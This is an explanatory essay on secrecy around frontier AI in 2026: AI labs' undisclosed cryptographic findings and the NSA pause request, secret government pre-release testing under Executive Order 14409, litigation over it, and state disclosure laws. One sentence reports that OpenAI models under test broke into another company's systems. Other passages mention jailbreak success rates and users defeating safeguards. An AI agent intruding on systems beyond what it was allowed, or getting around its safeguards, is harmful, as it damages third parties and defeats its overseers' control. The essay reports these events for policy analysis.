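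AI companies at first published what their models found. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published on July 28, described an attack on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and another on a weakened version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. ITWeb reports that the first cut the estimated effort to break HAWK's smallest version by a factor of about 67 million. HAWK's designers withdrew it from NIST's selection process the next day, so disclosure removed a weak scheme before anyone depended on it. Willison (2026) quoted the cryptographer Matthew Green's view that there could be no better time for AI to become good at this work, since the world was just choosing its new standards.

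The companies also had findings they did not publish. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been telling the government since the summer about unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. They told the NSA and CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models. The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work.

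HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* describes a more limited request, under which only small, tightly defined teams would continue such research in close coordination with the NSA. According to VandeHei, it was unclear whether all the companies had paused. The NSA did not immediately respond when AFP asked about the request, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026).

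The talks stayed secret until rumours about a separate discovery drew attention to the subject. *How to Respond Not if but When* (Knodel, 2026) recounts that Anthropic privately showed several cryptographers its new findings on lattices in November. According to the timeline in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote on November 25 that he was virtually certain the companies were holding back major cryptographic results. Four days later the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Charles Hoskinson, who said he had received a briefing, posted a hash of the main paper's title. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and posting one lets people prove later that they already knew a secret. But anyone can compute the hashes of likely titles and look for a match, and by the next morning someone had recovered the title.

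Anthropic published four papers that evening, November 30. The main result was a faster way for a quantum computer to solve some of the problems behind NIST's lattice standards, but only for keys much larger than anyone uses. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a newly formed group of more than 20 cryptographers, confirmed that the attack fell far short of breaking the standards. The mathematician Elliot Glazer complained that keeping such a harmless result secret for weeks had caused "unnecessary panic".

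On December 2 the government announced something more serious. The NSA called the companies' new discoveries, together with possible advances in quantum computing, a "significant threat", according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. It told agencies with national-security systems to move to post-quantum methods and to isolate any system they could not fix immediately. In a separate, calmer statement, the NSA and two other government bodies said that recent advances in AI did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography. Ollie Whitehouse, technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told the *Financial Times* that there had been a new discovery and that it was valid.

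In a joint statement on December 5, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that each company, while testing unreleased models, had independently discovered flaws in certain cryptographic methods on which internet security depends. Because the flaws are mathematical, no software patch can remove them, but NIST's post-quantum standards do not share them. The companies had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or say exactly when they had made the discoveries. They were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks, and they planned to finish replacing their own encryption in the first half of 2027, several years early. They defended testing their models' cryptographic abilities before release, citing an essay that the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser had published the day before, and did not announce a pause.

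*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports caution in disclosing a discovery, particularly when defenders need time to replace a system in use, but opposes slowing discovery itself. Goldwasser argues that confidence in a cipher comes from its surviving determined attacks, and that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few companies. She won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on the foundations of cryptography. She also co-founded a company that sells encryption products, and OpenAI and Anthropic have their own reasons to want the research to continue.

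The companies' separate discoveries support Goldwasser's point about containment. However, the companies have similar models and enormous computing budgets, so their success does not prove that a weaker Chinese developer could do the same this year. The NSA was also reasonably concerned that an attack, once worked out, can be stolen even if it is never published, and Goldwasser's distinction does not remove that concern. A smaller team with better security would reduce the risk of theft while still letting the government learn which systems to replace first. If the NSA requested only that, it and Goldwasser disagree less than the word "pause" suggests.

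The details of the attack easily meet the second premise, because defenders can start replacing their encryption without knowing how the attack works, whereas an adversary would need those details. Secrecy also helps protect messages that have already been copied, which new encryption cannot do. The NSA warned that adversaries already collect encrypted messages to read later. Someone who copied a message in 2025 will be able to read it whenever the attack becomes practical, even if the sender has since changed systems.

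The warning inevitably gave away part of the secret. Once the companies and the government had recommended the new standards, specialists could infer that the trouble lay in the old ones. When people asked which systems the discovery affected, Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, told them to assume that it was anything using RSA or elliptic curves, according to Globes' *האזהרה של ענקיות הטכנולוגיה*. On December 3 Google and Mozilla announced that they would move away from the elliptic curve P-256. Foreign intelligence agencies now have a better idea of where to look. But without the warning, banks and hospitals would have stayed on their old schedules, and they would have been safe only until someone else found the same weaknesses.

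### Theft, rediscovery and short leads

The third premise has a mixed record. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb, although the project had far stricter security than any AI company. Hoskinson's hash was a much smaller leak, but it shows how quickly a secret can get out once its owners brief outsiders, even if everyone means well. Chinese companies have security lapses too. In January 2025, according to AI Frontiers, security researchers found a way into DeepSeek's databases.

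Rediscovery is often a greater threat than theft, because better security does not prevent it. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that worked through problems at length before answering. The company hid the model's full reasoning, partly for competitive reasons, and published little about the training. Four months later DeepSeek released a model with similar scores in mathematics and programming, along with a paper explaining its method. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that models with downloadable weights trailed the best models by about three months on average. Schneier says that the security company Aisle reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples from Mythos with smaller public models, though a flaw is easier to find once someone has announced where it is.

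These lags limit what secrecy can achieve. Keeping a discovery secret from a rival six months behind gives defenders roughly six months, or less if the rival steals it. That is ample time to repair a web browser, but probably too little to replace the encryption in bank machines, cars and medical devices around the world. If the companies made their discoveries in the summer, a rival six months behind could make them in early 2027, before even OpenAI and Anthropic are due to finish replacing their own systems.

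The estimate is rough, because a lag in general ability may not match the lag in a specialised field, and a rival might not look in the right place. Differential cryptanalysis stayed secret for so long partly because few people outside government worked on ciphers. Many more do now, and some of them have AI models to help. A secret that depends on special data or huge computing power should last longer than one that depends on a clever idea. Weights are safer from rediscovery than methods, since nobody will reproduce another company's weights by chance.

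### Accountability for secret decisions

The Manhattan Project is also a poor precedent for the fourth premise. In 1943 Senator Harry Truman, who led an investigation into wasteful military spending, asked about some of the project's expensive plants, but the secretary of war persuaded him to stop. Truman learned the details only after he became president in April 1945, less than four months before he used the bomb. Modern intelligence committees have more power than he had as a senator, but the Government Accountability Office found staffing problems at the Pentagon that make it unsafe to assume today's overseers can do the job. For AI they also face Deeks's "double black box".

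The NSA's request shows another weakness, which is that a private request to a company need not cite any law or leave anything for a judge to review. By contrast, the secrecy orders of 1978 rested on a statute and named a particular invention, so Davida could publicise his order and his university could object to it. OpenAI and Anthropic were formally free to refuse, but both depend on the government's goodwill. Nobody outside the talks could object on behalf of people whose messages might be exposed. VandeHei compares the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime.

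Outside experts can fill part of the gap. The review group saw Anthropic's lattice papers in draft and published its own assessment of the danger. It has also urged AI companies to share what they tried, which systems withstood attack and how much effort they spent on each. If 20 independent cryptographers could examine the more dangerous findings in confidence, they could tell the public whether the official warnings were proportionate without revealing the attack. For now the public has to rely on the two companies that made the discoveries and on officials in Washington and London. Their accounts agree, but the NSA's job includes breaking other countries' codes as well as protecting American ones, so it has an interest in what stays secret.

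### Openness and racing

Some people defend secrecy because it preserves a lead. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. He thought more openness would mostly be good in the short term, because more people could use and improve the technology. But he worried about the period when developers are close to building extremely powerful AI. A developer well ahead of its rivals can stop for several months to make its system safe, but one with a lead of a few weeks may lose the race if it stops. Openness about code and science could help rivals catch up, so that the leader could no longer take time for precautions without risking the race.

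Bostrom considered openness about safety techniques and goals plausibly beneficial even in the long run, since other developers can adopt the techniques and outsiders can see what a developer intends. He was less sure about openness on capabilities. He added that the answer depends partly on whose interests count. Faster progress may benefit people alive today, some of whom would otherwise die before a cure arrives, while future generations have more to gain from avoiding a catastrophe. The paper analyses incentives and offers no measurements. It also assumes that a leader would spend its extra time on safety, though it might equally use the time to extend its lead.

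Secrecy can also make a race worse by causing each side to overestimate the other. In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range nuclear missiles. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the belief by boasting, and Soviet secrecy made his boasts hard to check. John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960 and sped up American missile programmes soon after taking office. In September 1961, with the help of satellite photographs, US intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had only 10 to 25 launchers for such missiles, which meant that the United States was ahead.

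Governments could make the same mistake about AI. Officials who know only that a rival has an unreleased model may assume the worst, especially if the company that built it publicises its best results and hides its failures. If they respond by funding a crash programme with fewer safety tests, the rival will feel justified in doing the same. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warned that an American Manhattan Project for AI would provoke China, and that neither the project nor its huge data centres would stay hidden. Disclosure would calm such fears only if rivals could verify what they were told.

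But the end of the missile gap also shows that openness can be dangerous. In October 1961 a senior Pentagon official announced that the United States was far stronger than the Soviet Union. Some historians think that exposing Soviet weakness contributed to Khrushchev's decision to put missiles in Cuba the following year. A weak country may hide its capabilities to deter an attack, and disclosure may push it to act recklessly. Openness can also speed up imitation. In August 1945 the American government published the Smyth Report, an account of how it had built the atomic bomb, and Soviet scientists translated and studied it.

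*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents a mathematical model in which several teams compete to build a powerful AI and each may gain speed by taking fewer precautions. If every team regards losing as at least as bad as a disaster, and all can see one another's abilities, the leader can take precautions only in proportion to its lead. If two teams discover that they are level, both abandon nearly all precautions. The model therefore predicts more danger when teams know more about each other, the opposite of what the missile gap suggests.

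The two results are compatible because they concern different situations. In 1960 the Americans wrongly thought they were behind, and accurate information removed a reason to hurry. In the model, the leader may learn from accurate information that its rival is right behind it. Disclosure should therefore reduce racing when people think a wide gap is narrow or reversed, and increase it when they think a narrow gap is wide. The case for secrecy depends on which situation applies. The gap between leading AI models is often a matter of months, which somewhat favours secrecy, but most of that closeness is already apparent from public models, so hiding a test score will do little to conceal it.

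### When the argument succeeds

The national-security argument justifies keeping a piece of information secret only if those who want secrecy can identify an adversary and describe what the information would newly allow it to do. The description must be as specific as "China could read these recorded messages"; "China is competing with us" is too vague. The secret must also be likely to last long enough for defenders to use the time, given that others may steal or rediscover the information. Someone independent must be able to see the information, understand it and object with some effect. Even if these conditions are met, secrecy should cover only the dangerous part of the information and end when that part is no longer dangerous.

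| Information | Case for secrecy | What can usually be public |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of the most capable models | Strong, if the developer can protect them | The model's existence, test results and general safeguards |
| Training methods | Moderate, and often short-lived | Methods that mainly improve safety |
| Vulnerabilities found by a model | Strong until defenders have had time to act | Their number, their severity and a date for disclosure |
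| Evaluation scores | Weak | Scores and error rates, without the prompts that worked |
| Safety incidents | Weak once the weakness is gone | What happened and how long the company took to notice |
| Rules of use | Weak, except for tactical details | Who may use a system, for what, and who must approve |

By these standards, OpenAI and Anthropic are right to withhold their methods of attacking encryption for now. Whether to withhold the exact dates of the discoveries is harder to judge. The dates might help a rival estimate how much work the attack takes, but they would also show how long the companies and the government waited before warning the public. The case for hiding the NSA's request is much weaker. A foreign spy would have learned from it that the agency took the research seriously, which the NSA itself announced on December 2. If the request had been public, American legislators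 could have asked under what authority an intelligence agency was asking private companies to stop a line of research.

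## Government testing of AI models under unpublished rules

The US government has a standing process for examining AI models before their developers release them. In June 2026, President Trump ordered officials to create it, and by August they had written the rules. Only officials and selected companies have received the full text, though outsiders have seen press summaries.

### Tests, results and rules

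A government that tests AI models can keep secret the contents of its tests, each model's results, and the rules for which models it tests and what happens afterwards. Secrecy is easiest to justify for the contents of the tests, because a developer that obtained the questions could train its model on them and inflate its score. Some hacking tests also contain working attacks on real software.

The case for hiding test results is weaker when the public can already use the model, because a score helps buyers and gives attackers little information that they could not find themselves. A result showing that an unreleased model can break into a particular kind of system may have to be withheld until defenders have acted.

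The rules cover which developers take part, how long officials have to test a model, who may use it early and what officials can do if it performs badly. Most of this information would be of little use to attackers. The case for publishing the threshold at which a model qualifies for testing is less clear, because a developer could use that information to keep a model just below the threshold.

The Federal Reserve has faced similar choices in its stress tests, which estimate whether large banks would survive a severe recession. It publishes which banks it tests, the imagined recession, each bank's result and how the result affects the capital the bank must hold. For years it kept the details of its models secret, partly because banks could rearrange their holdings to look safer than they were. It never hid the rules on which banks were tested and what followed from the result. Banking groups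 sued over the secrecy in December 2024, and in October 2025 the Fed proposed publishing the models as well.

### Why governments publish rules

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant proposed that an action affecting other people's rights is unjust if announcing the principle behind it would provoke enough resistance to make the action fail. For example, an official who gave political donors early access to new AI models could hardly say so publicly. But Kant recognised that a ruler too strong to fear resistance can announce an unjust principle openly, so a rule that passes this test may still be bad.

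Kant's test allows some secrets. A legislature can openly debate a law that allows surprise searches, even though the police cannot announce which house they will search tomorrow. The political theorist Dennis Thompson similarly argued in *Democratic Secrecy* (1999) that a democracy may keep a secret if its citizens have had a chance to debate whether to keep that kind of secret.

The legal philosopher Lon Fuller made publication one of the basic requirements of law. In *The Morality of Law* (1964), he imagined a king, Rex, who wrote a legal code and promised to decide cases by it but kept its contents a state secret, which his subjects resented. Fuller conceded that few people read most laws, but he argued that those who do can influence how others behave, that critics need to see a rule before they can object to it, and that the public can't check whether officials follow unpublished rules.

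Fuller was writing about laws that people must obey, but his argument also applies to the White House framework, which the White House calls voluntary. The framework helps decide which banks, hospitals and software firms can use a powerful model before everyone else, and the firms left out have not agreed to it. If it affected only developers who had read it and agreed to it, there would be a good case for keeping it private, since companies that sign a contract do not usually owe the public a copy. Fuller's point about checking officials would still apply, because they are using public power even when the developer consents. The framework is also voluntary only to the extent that developers are free to refuse.

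### What Executive Order 14409 provides

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on June 2, 2026. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency 60 days to build a "classified benchmarking process" for the cyber capabilities of AI models and to set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". They also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. The order does not mention CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. It only requires the lead officials to consult the commerce secretary, through the director of the standards institute that CAISI belongs to.

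The order's wording leaves the NSA director's role somewhat unclear. It describes the benchmark, the threshold and the sharing of assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", then gives the director "such a determination", in consultation with other officials. The phrase most naturally refers to deciding whether a model is covered, though it could also mean setting the threshold. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, read it more broadly, as letting the director decide when to share assessments. Under any of these readings, an intelligence agency makes the central decision using an unpublished measure.

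Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model in development is covered. If it is, the developer can let officials use it for up to 30 days before it plans to give the model to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. The 30 days are counted back from this limited release, although many accounts say they are counted back from public release. Suppose a developer plans to give a model to selected banks on October 1 and to everyone on November 1. Officials could start using it on September 1. If the 30 days were counted back from public release, officials could not start until October 2, when the banks already had the model.

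Even Protect Democracy, the nonprofit that later sued over the framework, has described the period in two ways. Its *Complaint* (2026) says officials have the model before any other entity does. Its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), filed the same day, refers to access before the model's "release". Both documents call the access exclusive, a word the order doesn't use. The difference matters to a software firm hoping to become a trusted partner, because under the order's wording it has to wait for the government to finish.

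Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in it authorises a mandatory system of licensing or preclearance for new models. This stops officials from relying on the section to require a licence, but does not affect any powers they have under other laws. It is therefore narrower than a ban on licensing, though people often call it one.

The order cites no specific statute as the basis for the scheme, only the president's authority under "the Constitution and the laws of the United States". A president can invite companies to cooperate without a special statute, but officials would need one to stop a company from releasing a model.

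### The reported halt to CAISI's publications

CAISI had by then carried out more than 40 evaluations of AI models and published some of them. In September 2025 it reported that when testers used a common trick to get round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models it tested. A business could use those figures to choose a supplier. They gave attackers very little help, since anyone could download DeepSeek's model and try the trick.

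On June 9, a week after Trump signed the order, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the White House was reining in CAISI. On June 26, Senator Budd wrote to the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, about reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He supported the administration's security aims and praised the NSA's expertise, but argued that published evaluations help other researchers and said CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He asked the White House to let CAISI keep publishing "to the extent possible".

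Budd relied on press reports and quoted no written instruction, so the exact scope of the halt is unclear. Some caution would be reasonable, because CAISI tests unreleased American models under agreements with their developers, and a detailed report could expose trade secrets or show attackers what to try. Neither concern applies to a downloadable Chinese model that is already in use. If the halt applied to every evaluation, it also stopped reports on Chinese models, the publications that best served the administration's aim of competing with China.

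### The June export controls

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers export controls on sensitive technology. On June 12 it gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with a directive covering Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic suspended access to both models worldwide. Protect Democracy says the government had never before used this export-control authority to restrict access to an AI model.

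It is unclear whether Commerce demanded a worldwide shutdown. The nonprofit Protect Democracy wrote in its *Freedom of Information Act Request* (2026) that the department had ordered one, but in its complaint it wrote only that the directive "resulted in" the suspension. Export controls normally restrict access by foreigners, and a company that cannot identify its foreign users within 90 minutes may have to cut off all users.

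The administration worried that users could get round the models' security restrictions, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules*. The government then allowed an undisclosed group of trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, after working out safeguards with Anthropic. In late June, OpenAI agreed in private negotiations, with no public order, to limit its forthcoming models to partners that the government had vetted.

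Safeguards that users can defeat are a good reason to delay a model with strong hacking abilities, and 18 days is a short delay. But ten days after signing an order that disclaimed any mandatory preclearance, the administration had shown that it could take a product off the market in an afternoon. No public evidence shows that officials threatened a company with export controls for declining to take part in the voluntary framework, and the larger developers had their own reasons to want early contact with the government. Still, any developer considering the framework in August would have known what had happened, and might reasonably have thought it risky to refuse.

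### The framework

Officials finished the document by their deadline, and it is dated July 31. Most of what outsiders know about its contents comes from Axios, whose sources had been briefed on White House meetings. Protect Democracy's memorandum collects these reports.

| Question | Executive Order 14409 | Reported contents of the framework |
|---|---|---|
| Which models? | Those above a classified threshold of cyber capability | Closed models with advanced capabilities that could threaten national security |
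| Open-source models? | Not mentioned | Excluded |
| How long do officials have? | Up to 30 days | 30 days |
| Who reviews the model? | The NSA director decides whether it is covered | Officials from several parts of the administration |
| May employees use it meanwhile? | Not mentioned | Only with restrictions, in a secure environment that logs access |
| What if it does badly? | Not mentioned | Not reported |

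If the reports are right, the framework restricts how a company's own staff use a new model, which the order does not cover. This restriction would interrupt the internal deployment that developers increasingly rely on for their research, and could slow a company by up to a month with each new model. It would also address some of the dangers of internal use. The policy is significant, and the government has never publicly announced it.

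The exclusion of open-source models also deserves a public explanation. An open model is harder to control than a closed one with the same abilities, because nobody can recall its weights once people have downloaded them. Outsiders can only guess at the reason for the exclusion. Officials may have thought a voluntary American scheme could do nothing about foreign developers, or they may have wanted to avoid burdening small American ones.

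The reports don't describe what officials do when they dislike what they find. Officials might ask for changes, request a delay or use export controls. A developer would want to know which before handing over its model, and so would its investors and competitors.

### Complaints and the White House's reply

Businesses that build products on other companies' models were among the first to object. Arthur Rothrock runs Legion LegalTech, which makes AI software for lawyers and sued the government on June 23 over the export controls. The *Declaration of Arthur E. Rothrock* (2026) supports Protect Democracy's request for a quick court order. A law firm that uses such software has a practical reason to want to know the rules even if no official contacts it, because its supplier could lose access to a model without warning.

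Josh Becker, a California state senator, also filed a declaration. Protect Democracy argued that his legislature faced votes on AI standards without having seen the federal ones, and that outside testers could not tell whether the government's review covered the failures they were studying. In July, models that OpenAI was testing had broken into another company's systems. Within about six weeks, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on the incident, and the research groups METR and Redwood published an analysis of roughly 1,300 records of the agents' behaviour. The government has not told the public whether its framework covers such behaviour.

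Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, accused Trump of failing to protect the country from AI. According to TechRadar, the White House replied that parts of the evaluation legitimately needed to stay secret and that national security tests could contain classified information. That is a good reason to withhold tests, but the critics had mostly asked for the rules. The White House also said it had no duty to "broadcast" unclassified documents, and so came close to admitting that they were not secret for security reasons.

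### Protect Democracy's lawsuit

Protect Democracy sent its request to four agencies on August 7, asking for the text of the framework, the names of companies taking part or under consideration, and the legal authority for the scheme. It also asked for similar records about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse that the government launched in July to help companies find and repair software vulnerabilities. As it stated in its complaint, it did not ask for the classified benchmark or threshold.

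The Office of the National Cyber Director replied on August 17 that limited resources would keep it from answering within the usual 20 working days. Protect Democracy sued on September 1 and filed a motion asking the court to order the agencies to finish their searches by September 15 and, by September 30, to hand over the records or justify withholding them (Protect Democracy, 2026).

The nonprofit wanted speed because Congress, which had not seen GOLD EAGLE's terms, had to decide whether to renew a law the programme appears to depend on. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shields companies from some lawsuits when they share information about threats. That protection was due to expire on September 30, and a senior official had said that without it "this effort is fundamentally challenged".

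By mid-September the White House science office had released 132 pages. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026), Marcus reproduces the first 20, which are almost entirely greyed out. He could learn almost nothing from the release except that Kratsios and the government's chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions.

On September 15, Protect Democracy narrowed its request in a court report filed jointly with the government. According to Bot Mutiny, Protect Democracy now sought the framework's text, the terms on which AI companies take part in GOLD EAGLE, the documents naming trusted partners, and the legal authority for both schemes. It no longer asked for a list of the developers in the framework. The government answered on October 30 by withholding every record it had found.

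The index it supplied lists 28 messages to AI companies, sent between June 25 and September 17, naming trusted partners cleared to use a covered model before release. That is more than two a week, so officials were clearing customers regularly. They started more than a month before finishing the framework, which suggests that the written rules partly recorded an existing practice.

The government identified only one document for the legal authority, a draft executive order dated May 24 that includes a discussion with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. The government listed no later legal opinion. The index also contains no document described as the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE. Perhaps nobody wrote any terms down, or the search missed them.

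### How strong are the government's grounds?

The government says the framework is classified, but the White House official's remark in August implied it was not. He may have been speaking loosely, or officials may have classified the text later. Under Obama's classification order, an agency can classify a document after someone has requested it, but only document by document and with a senior official personally involved. A judge could ask when the framework was classified and who approved it. If the framework includes the classified threshold, the government could black out that passage and release the rest. It says it cannot safely release any part of the seven pages, even though the index gives their title.

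Its argument from the 2015 information-sharing act also looks weak when applied to the framework itself. The act protects warnings and defensive measures that others share with the government, but officials wrote the framework. The argument may work better for messages that contain information from companies.

The government also claims that the framework is protected as part of its internal deliberations. The Supreme Court held in *NLRB v. Sears* (1975) that this protection covers the discussion before a decision but not the policy an agency adopts, partly because Congress did not want agencies to operate by "secret law". The draft executive order is easier to protect on this ground than the finished framework.

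The privilege for presidential communications is harder to overcome in court, because it can cover final documents as well as drafts. In autumn 2026, a judge rejected the government's claims that deliberation and legal advice protected a legal memo on military strikes against boats, but was still considering its claim of presidential privilege, according to CBS News' *Justice Department withholds memo on Qatari-donated Air Force One, invoking presidential privilege*. In 2013, however, Ellen Huvelle, a federal judge in Washington, ordered the release of an unclassified presidential directive on foreign aid because the government had circulated it well beyond the president's advisers. She warned against governing by "secret law". Her decision does not bind other judges, but it should help Protect Democracy, because the White House discussed its framework with private companies.

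Whether the government may withhold the names of trusted partners is harder to decide. The government says it drew the names from confidential customer lists, and a company can reasonably expect officials to keep such a list private. But officials helped choose which customers to clear, so the final selection is partly the government's own work. Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on any of these arguments by early November.

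### Britain's institute and the companies' accord

Other testers could partly offset this secrecy if they had access to the same models. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023, has tested American models before release. In late 2024 it and CAISI's predecessor jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and both published their findings. The White House has since reportedly asked companies to withhold new models from the British institute until American tests finish.

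The United States may have wanted fewer people to hold a dangerous model while it decided what to do. It may also have wanted to be the first to use anything the tests revealed. But testing in sequence wastes time when a company plans to release a model within weeks, and the British would have to hurry or delay the release. A second government testing at the same time might catch something the first had missed. If the report of this request is accurate, the request would reduce an independent check just as CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing its own checks.

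AI companies made their own commitments in September, in an accord on internal checks and outside audits. The public can learn more from an audit than from a company's own assurance, but only if someone publishes a meaningful part of it. An auditor could keep the test prompts confidential and still say which models it examined, how long it had, what the company refused to show it and whether it found serious problems. A report that only the company and the government can read might make a model safer, but outsiders would again have to rely on their assurances.

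### Which secrets the reasons would justify

The White House's security argument justifies hiding the benchmark's tasks, since publishing them would spoil the test and might give attackers useful methods. The order also disclosed that officials would classify the benchmark, so people could object to that choice, as Thompson's argument requires, but it did not mention that the framework would be secret.

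The exact threshold could also stay secret for a while to prevent gaming, though this argument is weaker than it first appears. Developers are best placed to game a threshold, and the order lets officials share their assessments with them. Outsiders could not game it even if they knew it. The government could at least publish a general description of the abilities that bring a model into the process and the number of models that have crossed the threshold.

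Attackers might target a trusted partner to reach an unreleased model, which is a security reason to hide some names. But when Anthropic announced early access to Mythos in April, it named Apple, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and several other partners. The government could let each partner choose whether to be named. It could publish the criteria for selecting partners in any case, because they would help a hospital learn how to apply while being of almost no use to a hacker.

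Protect Democracy fears that political donations could influence which partners the government chooses and how it treats AI companies, but it has produced no evidence that this has happened. If the criteria were public, unsuccessful applicants could compare themselves with the firms that were chosen and complain if something looked wrong. Secrecy makes corruption harder to detect and invites suspicion even when the selection is honest.

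The security reasons do not justify secrecy about the scheme's legal authority or about what officials may do when a model fails. A foreign government would learn nothing useful about an American model from knowing which statute the White House relies on. But a company deciding whether to volunteer needs to know whether a bad result would lead to a request for changes or another 90-minute deadline.

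## Disclosure laws, incident reports and whistleblower protection

The White House's testing scheme is voluntary, but California and the European Union already require AI developers to disclose some information, and New York and Illinois will do so from January 1, 2027. Under all four laws, the public gets some facts about released models and, usually, an account of the company's safety procedures. Reports of accidents, and of dangers from unreleased models, go to an authority that keeps them confidential.

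### The federal duty that Trump repealed

From October 2023 to January 2025, the federal government had its own compulsory reporting scheme. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents some control over industry for national defence. The order required companies to report to the government if they were training or planning to train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. They had to describe their plans, say who held the model's weights and how they were protected, and share the results of safety tests. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report their location and computing power.

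The companies reported in confidence, so the public learned little from the order. But officials could learn about a model while it was still in training, whether or not its developer wanted their help. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed collecting the reports every quarter. It had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, January 20, 2025. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that Illinois now uses the order's threshold, as do California and New York.

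### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. The law covers anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Most of the important duties apply only to "large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

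A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework describes how the company decides whether a model is dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, how it protects unreleased weights, and how it manages the risks of using models internally. If the company makes an important change to the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. When it releases a model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and say how much outside testers were involved.

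The company may redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe the kind of information it removed and explain why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years. Readers at least know that something is missing, which makes the redaction a shallow secret.

Other information goes only to the state's Office of Emergency Services. A developer has 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Every three months, large developers must also send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. These summaries could give California regular evidence about models that outsiders cannot try. But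 a developer may choose a different "reasonable schedule" just by informing the office in writing, and the law sets no standard for how thorough an assessment must be.

Californians cannot obtain the incident reports or the summaries through a records request. The state can share incident reports with legislators and the governor, though it may first remove what companies call trade secrets (CalMatters, 2025). The public will get an annual report that combines the incidents and omits the companies' names. The first is due on January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

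Only the attorney general can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Anthropic spent about that much on computing and infrastructure every half hour in the first half of 2026. A large company probably worries more about bad publicity and angry investors. The fines also apply only to large developers. A start-up that has trained a big enough model must report critical incidents, but if it has few sales, the law sets no civil penalty for failing to report, even if it has raised billions of dollars.

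### New York and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to replace it with a less strict version, which she signed in March 2026. She had objected that the original put broad duties on developers "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final law drops the outside audits and whistleblower protection in earlier drafts.

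The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now copies most of California's definitions and publication rules. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours and submit internal-use summaries every three months unless the state agrees to a different schedule. Large developers must also register with DIGIT, a new office inside the state's financial regulator, and pay for its work. The office may add reporting and publication requirements by regulation, so it could close some gaps without a new statute.

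New York also exempts incident reports from records requests. The exemption for internal-use summaries appears to contain a drafting error, because it cites section 1421 of the law while the duty to submit them is in section 1422. Someone requesting a summary could try to argue that the exemption doesn't apply, although the state could still rely on its ordinary protection for trade secrets.

Illinois is the only one of the three states to require an outside audit. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on July 6, 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days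 of receiving it.

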